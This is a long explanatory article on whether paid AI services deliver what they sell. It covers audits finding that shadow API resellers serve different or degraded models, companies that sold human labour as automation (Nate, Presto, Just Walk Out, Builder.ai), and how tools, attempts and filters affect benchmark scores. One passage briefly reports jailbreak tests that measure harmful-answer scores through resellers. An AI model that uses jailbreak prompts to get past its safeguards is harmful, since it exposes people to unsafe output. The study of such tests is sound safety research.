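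Song published a design for closed models in November 2026 that also relies on random checks but keeps the weights, hidden prompts and reasoning secret. The provider answers at normal speed and produces the proof afterwards. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k checks will find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ,

which is the same calculation as for the customer's 29 queries. Song uses many more checks because a dishonest provider could generate proofs in private until one happened to pass. If half of the computation is wrong, 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have a chance of only about 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in a trillion. The design checks three parts of the process this way, for a total of 315 checks.

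But with these settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work. Song's system is also still far from handling a model of commercial size. In a less demanding version with 153 checks, one proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

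## How often do resellers serve a different model from the one they sell?

Nobody knows how often resellers serve a different model, because nobody has tested a representative sample and the tests rarely show why an answer differs. In the most widely quoted field study, 11 of 24 models sold by three resellers failed a fingerprint check. In another, 7 of 28 gave answers that did not fit the official version. Some of these resellers probably swapped models, but hidden instructions, changed settings and errors in the tests can produce the same results.

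### The shadow API audit

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, which are gateways that use their own credentials to sell access to models, bypass regional limits and don't document where they send requests. Shadow APIs exist partly because model makers don't sell everywhere. OpenAI's API, for example, is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran.

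Zhang and colleagues looked for such services by searching the public code behind papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used a shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those services' web addresses, which brought the totals to 187 papers and 17 shadow APIs. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

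Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services, labelled A, E and H, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each sold the same eight models, so there were 24 endpoints, counting each model on each service as one. They used a fingerprint test, LLMmap, which matched 11 endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly.

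| Model sold | Model the answers resembled | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek model | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length | A and H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | A |
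| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | A and E |

In four of the 11 failures, the answers resembled a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. A reseller has little reason to supply a better model than it sold, so some of these matches may be mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time. But Fang and colleagues, who developed the test based on obscure facts, found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest services. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints would fail.

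The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B looks especially doubtful. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the GPT-5 endpoints at A and E scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official endpoint. Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large as GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% on the same problems. A model of that size almost certainly didn't produce the GPT-5 endpoints' answers. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the services sent different requests to different models.

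In the audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA through Google's own API but averaged about 37% through the three shadow APIs. MedQA is a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The newsletter article *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cites this drop while explaining that resellers may send requests to a cheaper, inferior model. But LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, which makes the drop weaker evidence of substitution than it seems.

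Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. This is hard to check because customers can't see a gateway's reasoning settings, according to *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*. Reduced reasoning also seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, because DeepSeek-Chat scored 73% on the same questions through its official API without reasoning at length. The three services agreed with Google's version on almost the same share of questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. That suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier, but the cause can't be identified from the audit.

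#### Inconsistency, substitution and deceptive claims

Because of cases like this, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between what they measured and what they infer. They call any measured difference from the official service an "inconsistency", whatever its cause. They report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. They use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service offers one model for sale but the fingerprint matches another, whether or not the operator meant to deceive anyone.

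By these definitions, the medical exam result is an inconsistency. The GPT-4o-mini endpoint at H is a deceptive claim, and one of the better supported ones, since the fingerprint, the equality test and a sharp drop in its mathematics score are all evidence against the claim. "Deceptive" is still a strong word, because the finding rests on a statistical match and does not establish intent.

Differences between providers of the same model are very common and don't by themselves show that a provider has substituted another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found measurable differences in 14, which it attributes to compression and to variation in the low-level software that runs the model. Changed instructions, changed settings or an undisclosed search tool can also cause such differences, as Miao, Huang and colleagues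 point out in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026).

### What the resellers charged

Zhang and colleagues describe three pricing patterns, each with an example from their audit. In "discount substitution", the reseller charges the official price but seems to supply a much cheaper model, as reseller A did with GPT-5 if the doubtful match to GLM-4-9B is right. In a "resale markup", the reseller adds a small surcharge. Reseller H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B. In an "information premium", the reseller charges far more than the official price to customers who don't know better. Reseller A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and seems to have supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash.

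In this example, the model supplied was the more expensive one at Google's prices, although the audit describes the model supplied under an information premium as the cheaper one. The audit's own price list shows that Google charged $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model supplied, and $0.10 for 2.0 Flash. The customer still overpaid, because A charged $0.71 for what it called 2.0 Flash but sold 2.5 Flash under its real name for $0.09.

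Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how far accuracy fell below the official level, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Fang and colleagues found a clearer link with price when they compared versions sold on the same platform. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced version failed the test on five of them and the higher-priced version on one.

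A low price doesn't prove that a reseller has swapped the model, because resellers can get genuine access cheaply through corporate discounts or by splitting one subscription among several customers, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Some open accounts with stolen credit cards.

### GateScope's test of ten gateways

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways with a tool called GateScope. The tool sends questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and requires the model to set out its reasoning in a fixed format. Classifiers then use features such as whether the answer is right and how many steps it took to predict which model answered.

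The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own API. At the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. Five reached at least 89%, and the other four were at or below 71%. A hidden instruction or a lower reasoning setting could change the style of nearly every answer, so a share of 13% doesn't mean that another model wrote the remaining 87%. GateScope raised no false alarms when Fang and colleagues tried it on 12 honest services, but they did not test it with altered instructions or settings.

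#### Lost context and delay

Lin and colleagues also checked whether each service remembered earlier parts of a conversation. They told the model that it was a toy expert whose favourite toy was LEGO, later changed the favourite to Transformers, and asked about both at the end of 25 turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered both questions correctly in all five trials. One gateway's version answered one of them correctly in only one trial and the other in only two.

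A gateway might cause such forgetting by swapping models or by deleting the start of the conversation to save tokens. Some models also forget when no gateway is involved. GPT-4o-mini, accessed directly from OpenAI, answered the last two questions correctly in only one and two of five trials, respectively, while one gateway's version answered each correctly in four. Lost context is therefore a reason to investigate further, but five trials are too few to settle much.

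Delay is even weaker evidence, because it can vary with server load and network distance as well as with the model, and Lin and colleagues measured from one location. In their published figures, one gateway's shortest, median and longest GPT-4o delays on the mathematics questions are all about 2.24 times the official ones. The other gateways show the same pattern, each with its own multiple. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce such consistent ratios, so the delay figures deserve little weight, and the other tests are worth repeating.

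#### Billing

One gateway charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than the amount calculated from its own published prices and reported token counts. Another charged 7.6% more, and the other eight charged the calculated amount. This comparison would miss a gateway that overstated its token counts, which the next study looked for.

### Twenty gateways, tested twice

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 gateways that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). Half of the gateways charged less than the official price. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and at least two cheaper models usually got wrong. They sent each question five times to both the gateway and the official API.

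Seven of the ten cheap gateways gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive but not firm. Some of the differences were very large. The model that one cheap gateway sold as Claude Opus 5 got 41% of its answers right, compared with 100% for the official version.

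Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of gateway and model. Nine failed both times and 19 passed both times. Five failed only the first test and two only the second. One of those two was GPT-6 Astra from a gateway that charged the official price. It had matched the official version in the first round but scored 25 percentage points lower in the second. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, although it got the same questions right on other tries. One would expect this if the gateway sent some requests to an older model.

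Passing the test was weak evidence that a reseller hadn't substituted a closely related model. In simulations where OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna wrote a quarter of the answers sold as Astra, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. The detection rate rose to 78% when Luna wrote half of the answers.

#### Tools and tokens the customer didn't ask for

Some gateways also returned tool calls that the customer had ruled out. In the first round, four gateways returned a total of 30 such calls, 24 of them from one gateway. A fifth returned two requests for a web search, although Wu and colleagues had not offered the model any tools. That gateway may have added a search tool, but they could not tell whether any search took place. None of this happened in the second round. Wu and colleagues advise developers to make their own software reject forbidden tool calls, because a gateway might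 not pass the restriction on.

For one question, the official API reported 36 input tokens, while three gateways reported about 4,400. The extra tokens could be a long hidden system prompt or an inflated count. Six gateways let customers check their account balance, and at all six the charges matched the reported tokens and listed prices to the cent. One of the six was also among the three that reported extra tokens, so it charged its listed price for thousands of tokens that the customer had not sent.

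### Why these rates don't describe the whole market

Zhang and colleagues audited three of the 17 services and explicitly decline to extend their results to the other 14. They also counted endpoints, not calls, and an endpoint that fails the audit may swap the model on every call, a few calls or none. The audit therefore doesn't support the security company SOCRadar's claim that a swap happens in "nearly half of all calls across the 17 shadow APIs".

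Three services are also a very small sample, even with 24 endpoints, because one operator's decisions can affect all eight of its models. Service A failed for five models, H for four and E for two, so replacing one service with another could have changed the overall rate considerably.

The rate also depends on which models the researchers test. Fang and colleagues found inconsistent answers at 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Six of the seven were for Claude models, and a study of Claude alone would have found a much higher rate. GPT-5.4 passed on all six platforms.

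Each study's sample also depends on how it found its services. The 17 shadow APIs came from academic code, so services that researchers don't use are missing. Wu and colleagues mainly considered services with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and they added more cheap ones after a pilot study. The market also changes quickly, and four of the 17 shadow APIs had closed by the time the audit's latest version appeared.

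The rates also don't apply to the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the researchers used as their standard of comparison.

### What this means for research

Researchers who tested "GPT-5" through a shadow API may have tested a different model, and neither they nor their readers can tell. Of the 187 papers that Zhang and colleagues found, 116 had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The audit didn't repeat the papers' experiments, so it does not show that any of them is wrong. Many of the papers also appeared before the audit, and the services may have changed in between. Zhang and colleagues withhold the titles and do not accuse the researchers of misconduct, because no rule required the researchers to check.

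Safety research is particularly vulnerable because errors in either direction can mislead. Zhang and colleagues tried several jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. With one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs, so a researcher using one of those services would have thought the model safer than it is. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through OpenAI, which would have made it seem slightly less safe than it is.

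Zhang and colleagues recommend using official access wherever possible. Researchers who can't should record the service's full web address, the claimed model version, the date and the price tier, and publish these with the results. Before starting, they should run a fingerprint check and an equality test, measure accuracy in at least three separate sessions, and find out who legally operates the service. They should repeat a short check every day or every few thousand requests, since the reseller can change models at any time. They should also keep the raw answers, with the token counts and delays, so that others can re-examine them.

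Zhang and colleagues advise against using a service that fails any of the checks. Because the checks raise some false alarms, this advice will exclude some honest services, but for a researcher that does little harm compared with publishing results about the wrong model. One check may be too strict. It rejects a service if the standard deviation of its delay is more than 15% of the average. Lin and colleagues found that the delay of OpenAI's own GPT-4o varied by 35% to 67%, so GPT-4o would fail unless the rule applies to averages over whole sessions.

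Researchers in restricted regions can avoid resellers altogether by having a co-author in a country with official access run the experiments, or by running an open-weights model on their own computers. Zhang and colleagues also want conferences to tell reviewers to treat an undisclosed or unchecked reseller like a dataset of unknown origin.

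## When has the advertised AI been people or ordinary software?

In at least one well-documented case, people did a large part of the work that a company advertised as automated. Presto Automation told investors that its drive-through system eliminated human order taking. According to findings that Presto neither admitted nor denied, the original version of its own technology recognised the customer's speech, but workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere entered every order. US prosecutors allege much the same about the shopping app Nate, whose founder has pleaded not guilty. Two better-known stories have weaker support. Amazon's Just Walk Out shops used human reviewers, but Amazon disputes how often they checked a purchase before the customer got a receipt. The story that 700 engineers posed as Builder.ai's chatbot is probably false.

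### What the hidden workers do

Companies use people behind AI products in three main ways, which news reports often confuse. Asking what would happen to the product if all the workers stopped working helps tell them apart.

| Role | What the workers do | If they all went home |
|---|---|---|
| Human fallback | Take over cases the software can't handle | Those cases would fail or contain more mistakes |
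| Human review for training | Label past cases so that the software can learn from them | Customers would notice nothing at first, but the software would improve more slowly |
| Human work sold as automation | Do the task itself | The product would stop |

Fallback and training are both normal practice, and neither is deceptive unless the company denies it or gives false figures. The same worker can do both, since a correction to today's order can become training data for next month's model. There is no sharp line between fallback and human work sold as automation. Workers who step in on 2% of requests are a fallback, but a company that needs them for 98% is mostly selling their labour.

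### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 and opened its app to the public in July 2020. A user who found a pair of trainers on a shop's website could buy them with one tap, and the app would choose the size, fill in the addresses and confirm the purchase. Saniger told investors that AI did this "without human intervention". Two funds invested $4 million each in early 2020, and investors put in about $34 million more in 2021.

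The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, alleges instead in its *Complaint* (2025) that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand. In June 2021, the month the second round of investment closed, an employee told Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The criminal charges are similar. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Nate used hundreds of these contractors. It acknowledges that Nate had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but alleges that the result could never complete purchases consistently.

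Ordinary software took over some of the work in the autumn of 2021, when Saniger allegedly had engineers build bots ahead of the holiday shopping season. These programs could buy only from websites they had been set up for. Saniger had earlier told investors why bots were inferior. According to one of Nate's presentations, they "crash every time the merchant adds a new product to the site".

Investors tried to check the automation claims. In February 2020, an employee of one fund asked Saniger how often "a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% of the time for Nate's target customers and main shopping sites. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at that point. The same employee had successfully bought something through the app. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during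 demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors, so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly.

Most of Nate's staff allegedly didn't know either. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. In June 2022, The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Saniger allegedly responded that people helped only with payment risk, data labelling, training and "edge cases", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost almost all of their investment.

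The SEC sued Saniger in April 2025, and prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty and received bail on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel said both cases were still in their early stages, with a status conference in the criminal case due on 5 November.

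The allegations are one side's account, and no court had ruled on them by June. But they rest partly on dated messages that the defence can challenge and a court can examine. If the message about the automation rate is genuine, it is strong evidence of whether people or software did the work. Whether Saniger meant to deceive investors is a separate question.

### Presto Voice

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. The main source on it is the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order that settled its case against the company.

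From November 2021 to September 2022, every unit Presto had in commercial use ran on speech technology owned by a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology" in its filings. It mentioned Hi Auto as a partner in one press release, but the SEC found that this didn't make clear how much Presto depended on Hi Auto.

In September 2022, Presto began installing a version based on its own technology. The software turned the driver's speech into text and displayed it to a worker at a remote site, who entered the order. The software then read a confirmation aloud to the driver. AI was doing part of the job, but the system couldn't process a single order without a person, even though Presto was telling investors that its product "eliminat[es] human order taking".

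Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no "intervention". It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, not by remote workers. If remote workers entered all 100 of a restaurant's orders and restaurant staff helped with five, Presto's "non-intervention" rate would still be 95%. Presto did not explain the measure until December 2023, when it put the average for restaurants using its own technology at 85%.

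One executive warned colleagues in October 2022 not to mention an "automation rate" to customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. Another objected in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". This was much closer to the truth than the filings, though slightly exaggerated, since AI did the speech recognition.

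In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders. That August, Presto claimed that its product took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*.

The 70% figure measures how often people stepped in, which may be more often than necessary. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, a later chief executive, Lefevre, argued that workers intervened too often, which kept the AI from learning to handle unusual orders. He could be right about the newer version, but his argument doesn't apply to the original, which couldn't finish an order by itself.

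An SEC investigation prompted Presto to disclose the remote workers in October 2023 and the 70% figure in November. In December it added that the figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that workers handled 100% of orders at most of the others. Until the November filing, even an analyst who covered Presto's shares had not known how much of the work people were doing.

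Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024. In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the securities laws but did not fine it, taking into account the company's poor finances, corrections and cooperation.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon opened its first shop with Just Walk Out in 2018. Customers take what they want from the shelves and leave, and Amazon charges them automatically. Amazon says it does this with cameras, sensors, deep learning and generative AI.

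*How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*, Theo Wayt's May 2023 article in The Information, reported that in mid-2022 more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that included labelling images and video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of workers but acknowledged both tasks. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which summarises the reporting, gives the widely quoted figure of about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50.

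Wayt's first article drew little attention until April 2024, when Amazon announced that it would remove the system from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods shops in the United States. A distorted version then spread online, which claimed that people in India watched shoppers live and rang up their purchases. Wayt wrote a second article for The Information about the distortion.

Amazon (2024) called the reports untrue, saying that its staff labelled data and "don’t watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". This denial did not rule out workers checking recordings before receipts went out, and an Amazon executive soon confirmed that this happened.

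That executive was Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, whom Del Rey (2024) interviewed in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* two weeks after the announcement. Kumar said the system estimates a confidence level for who took what, and a person may check the recording if that level is too low. He said people check a very small percentage of the videos but refused to give a number. Asked about 700 in 1,000, he said it "sounds high". He agreed that Amazon had labelled a significant portion of early purchases in its large shops, but said this was for training and did not happen while the system was producing receipts.

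Just Walk Out therefore had both human fallback and human review for training, and the dispute is about how much of each. If nearly all the 700 reviews took place after customers had their receipts, the software did almost all the work at the time of sale, but if most took place before, it relied heavily on human fallback. If some sales had more than one review, people looked at fewer than 700 of the 1,000 sales. Amazon wanted to cut reviews to between 20 and 50 per 1,000 sales, so it probably regarded them as a running cost. That fits fallback somewhat better than training, but it doesn't settle the question.

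Fortune (2024) reported that customers received their receipts anywhere from a few minutes to several hours after they left. The delay was a small clue that humans might be doing checks, but slow computing would also explain it.

Amazon's retreat from its big grocery shops is not good evidence that the AI was fake. Kumar told Del Rey that people on a large shopping trip want to see a running total, and the replacement, a trolley with a scanner and a screen, can show one. The trolleys also cost less. But experts suggested to Axios, in *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024), that the system had not been improving fast enough to pay for itself. Needing many reviewers would be one reason for that.

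In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its remaining 15 Go and 57 Fresh shops, according to Fortune (2026). Other businesses, such as hospitals and sports arenas, still use the technology at more than 360 locations in five countries, according to Amazon.

### Builder.ai and Kubient

Builder.ai, a London company founded in 2016, offered to help small businesses create apps and websites. It promoted a chatbot called Natasha as the world's first AI product manager, raised $450 million from investors including Microsoft, and reached a valuation of $1.5 billion. It went into liquidation in 2025 after evidence emerged that it had overstated its sales, according to a press report collected in the OECD's *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (2025). Despite the OECD title, the press report attributes the collapse to the overstated sales, not to false claims about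 AI.

Tech.co's *AI Chatbot Turns Out to Be 700 Engineers in India* reports that Builder.ai told investors it had generated $220 million when the true figure was $50 million, and that a lender seized $37 million after finding out. The article also describes the $220 million as a projection for 2024, so it is unclear whether the company misstated past sales or made a bad forecast, and the figures need a better source.

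The article also repeats the claim that made Builder.ai's collapse famous, that 700 engineers in India posed as the chatbot and built the apps themselves. Mashable, MSN, India's Business Standard and Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, ran similar headlines. Orosz (2025) later retracted the claim in *The Pulse #137* after talking to former Builder.ai engineers, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* calls it untrue.

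Former employees have a reason to defend their work, and Orosz doesn't prove that Builder.ai described its AI accurately. But the employees were in a position to know, and Orosz was correcting his own mistake. The rumour may also have mistaken ordinary programmers for people impersonating a chatbot, since a company that makes apps to order can employ hundreds of programmers to build them. If customers believed that AI wrote all the code, they could fairly complain about the advertising, but that would be a different complaint.

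Kubient allegedly never did the work it advertised. The company sold KAI, AI software meant to detect fake views of online advertisements, and told investors that KAI had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that the company had analysed "no actual data" to get that result. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

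### Why trying the product seldom exposed the people

Journalists, investigators and a lender did most of the exposing, and they relied on information that customers couldn't see.

| Case | What brought the facts out | What a customer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Nate | A news report, then internal messages in the SEC's case | A completed purchase |
| Presto | An SEC investigation, then Presto's own filings | A machine's voice and an order |
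| Just Walk Out | A news report, then Amazon's partial confirmation | A late receipt |
| Builder.ai | A lender's discovery about sales, according to press reports | A chatbot and an app |

People are harder to detect from their output than a calculator or a chess engine. A tester can expose a rigid tool by changing the format or the rules, but a person adapts. If a shop had redesigned its checkout page overnight, one of Nate's bots would probably have failed, while a worker in the Philippines would have managed as well as the AI Nate claimed to have. Such a test can rule out a simple script, but it can't distinguish a capable AI from a person.

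Delay is a better clue. Saniger allegedly told one fund that an average order took ten seconds, and the SEC alleges that manual processing took substantially longer. But because of the VIP list, an investor would have learned little from timing one purchase. A stronger test would be to place a hundred orders at once from accounts the company didn't recognise. Software might slow down a little, while a call centre without a hundred free workers would develop a queue. This test would have been less useful against Presto, whose workers only had to read a line of text and enter the order while the driver waited.

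A buyer or investor can also ask what share of requests the system completes with no person involved, including contractors and suppliers, and ask to see the logs. Mentioning contractors and suppliers matters because Presto could truthfully report that a high share of orders needed no help from restaurant staff. The logs matter more, because a company can lie. Nate's investor asked almost exactly the right question and, according to the SEC, got a false answer. The dashboard that prosecutors describe would have shown the actual rate.

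## Does a result achieved with tools count as the model's ability?

A result achieved with tools shows what a product can do, but not how much of the work the model did. Unlike Presto, which didn't disclose its remote workers, a company that lists its model's tools hides nothing, but readers still have to decide what its score measures. The score with tools is usually the one to use when choosing a product. Comparing models, or predicting how they will do on a new kind of task, also requires the score without tools.

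One reason to count results achieved with tools is that customers use the model with its tools. A customer who wants a sum done has no reason to care whether the weights or a Python interpreter did it, just as a client has no reason to care whether an accountant could do the books without a spreadsheet. A test that takes the tools away may therefore measure something that no customer uses. Another reason is that using a tool well is a skill. The model has to notice that it needs a tool, pick the right one, send it the right input and make sense of the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got some long sums wrong with a code tool because it skipped the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

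The argument for separate scores is that a tool helps only with the tasks it was made for. Stockfish greatly improved a weak model's moves in Tang's chess test, but it would not help the same model play bridge. A combined score can also mislead forecasters. If a model's score rises by 13 points in the year its maker adds web search, a line through the two results predicts another 13 points next year, but the company can add web search only once.

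Elon Musk's company xAI reported how its model Grok 4 did with a Python tool on the AIME and HMMT, two mathematics competitions that students take by hand. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, published in 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, argues that Grok 4 should not have had Python for these contests. A program can try thousands of cases in a problem meant to test whether a student can find a shortcut, so the same score with Python would reflect a different skill.

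There is a strong case for counting results achieved with tools as the model's ability, but only if customers get the same tools the testers had. Counting those results is no reason to leave out the score without tools, which a company can report with little extra work.

### One exam, with and without tools

Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which range from classics to quantum chemistry. R&D World (2026) collected the results that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for four leading models by June 2026.

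| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

The test conditions for Mythos Preview help explain its 7.9-point gain with tools. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, the version without tools could only reason, while the other could search the web, open pages and run code. Software also condensed the second version's working every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. Search can supply an obscure fact and code can do an exact calculation, but some of the gain may come from the chance to work for longer.

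Web search also lets a model find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam and had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that the model had retrieved an answer. Confirmed cases counted as wrong answers. Any cases that Opus 4.6 missed would make the tools look more useful than they were.

The gain of about 200 questions is a net figure. Tools probably also caused the model to miss some questions that it would have answered correctly alone, as happened when researchers fed agents corrupted search results.

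Tools also changed how the models compared. With tools, Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from 17.6 points to 12.3, perhaps because the weaker model had more gaps that a search could fill. Mythos 5 also lost its lead over Mythos Preview, which scored 0.2 points higher, a difference of only about five questions.

### Attempts, teams and settings

Giving a model more attempts can raise its score a great deal, even when the weights and tools stay the same. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are less independent because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so the gain is usually smaller.

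The 89% is useful to a customer only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Tests can do this for a computer program, but an exam question has no such check. Some systems instead ask the model several times and submit its most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 32%.

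Companies also run several copies of a model as a team. Scientific American reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam alone and 38.6% with tools, while Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several agents, scored 44.4%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, and Opus 4.8 at 84.3% and 88.5%. Comparing the Opus team with the single Mythos agent would put Opus ahead, even though Mythos scored higher in both setups.

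Settings can also affect results unexpectedly. Two days after releasing its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high". More reasoning had therefore not produced a better result.

Safety filters can lower a score without any change in the weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5, which has the same weights behind stricter filters, scored 84.3%, probably because of those filters. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of independent tests when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. It ranked much lower when the testers counted refusals as failures or measured Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 separately.

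### Do tools vindicate hybrid AI?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, argues that tool use vindicates neurosymbolic AI. This approach combines two old traditions in AI, training neural networks on examples and writing symbolic programs that follow explicit rules. A language model that writes a Python program and uses the result combines the two, since Python follows explicit rules. In his essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argues that influential researchers tried for decades to suppress the idea before vindicating it by accident.

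Hacker News user ACCount36 replied in *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* that this "looks like a surrender". The user argued that if giving a language model a Python interpreter is a victory for Marcus's approach, the big AI companies have been winning with it since 2022. Another user, xrd, answered that Marcus's point was that leaders in the field had dismissed the need for such things.

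The charge of surrender is a little unfair, because Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many and did not ask anyone to abandon it. But ACCount36 is right that the argument proves less as the definition of "neurosymbolic" gets wider. If every chatbot with a calculator is neurosymbolic, developers can learn little from the success of neurosymbolic AI about what to build next. A reader of Marcus's newsletter also objected to calling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, neurosymbolic.

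The exam scores support a modest version of Marcus's view, since all four models did better with tools. They don't show that tools account for most of the progress. Mythos 5 without tools beat GPT-5.5 with them, 59.0% to 52.2%, and also beat the previous year's Grok 4 Heavy, which used a team of agents. The companies ran their own tests, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large.

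In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls combining neural and symbolic approaches "not a panacea" and points out that the successful hybrid system he discusses was purpose-built. He would prefer a general system that could work out what each new task requires. People who want separate scores have the same worry about tools.

### Mathematics with and without a checker

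AI systems have attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, both with and without formal proof software. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard. It was built largely around Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the system needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score from a model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

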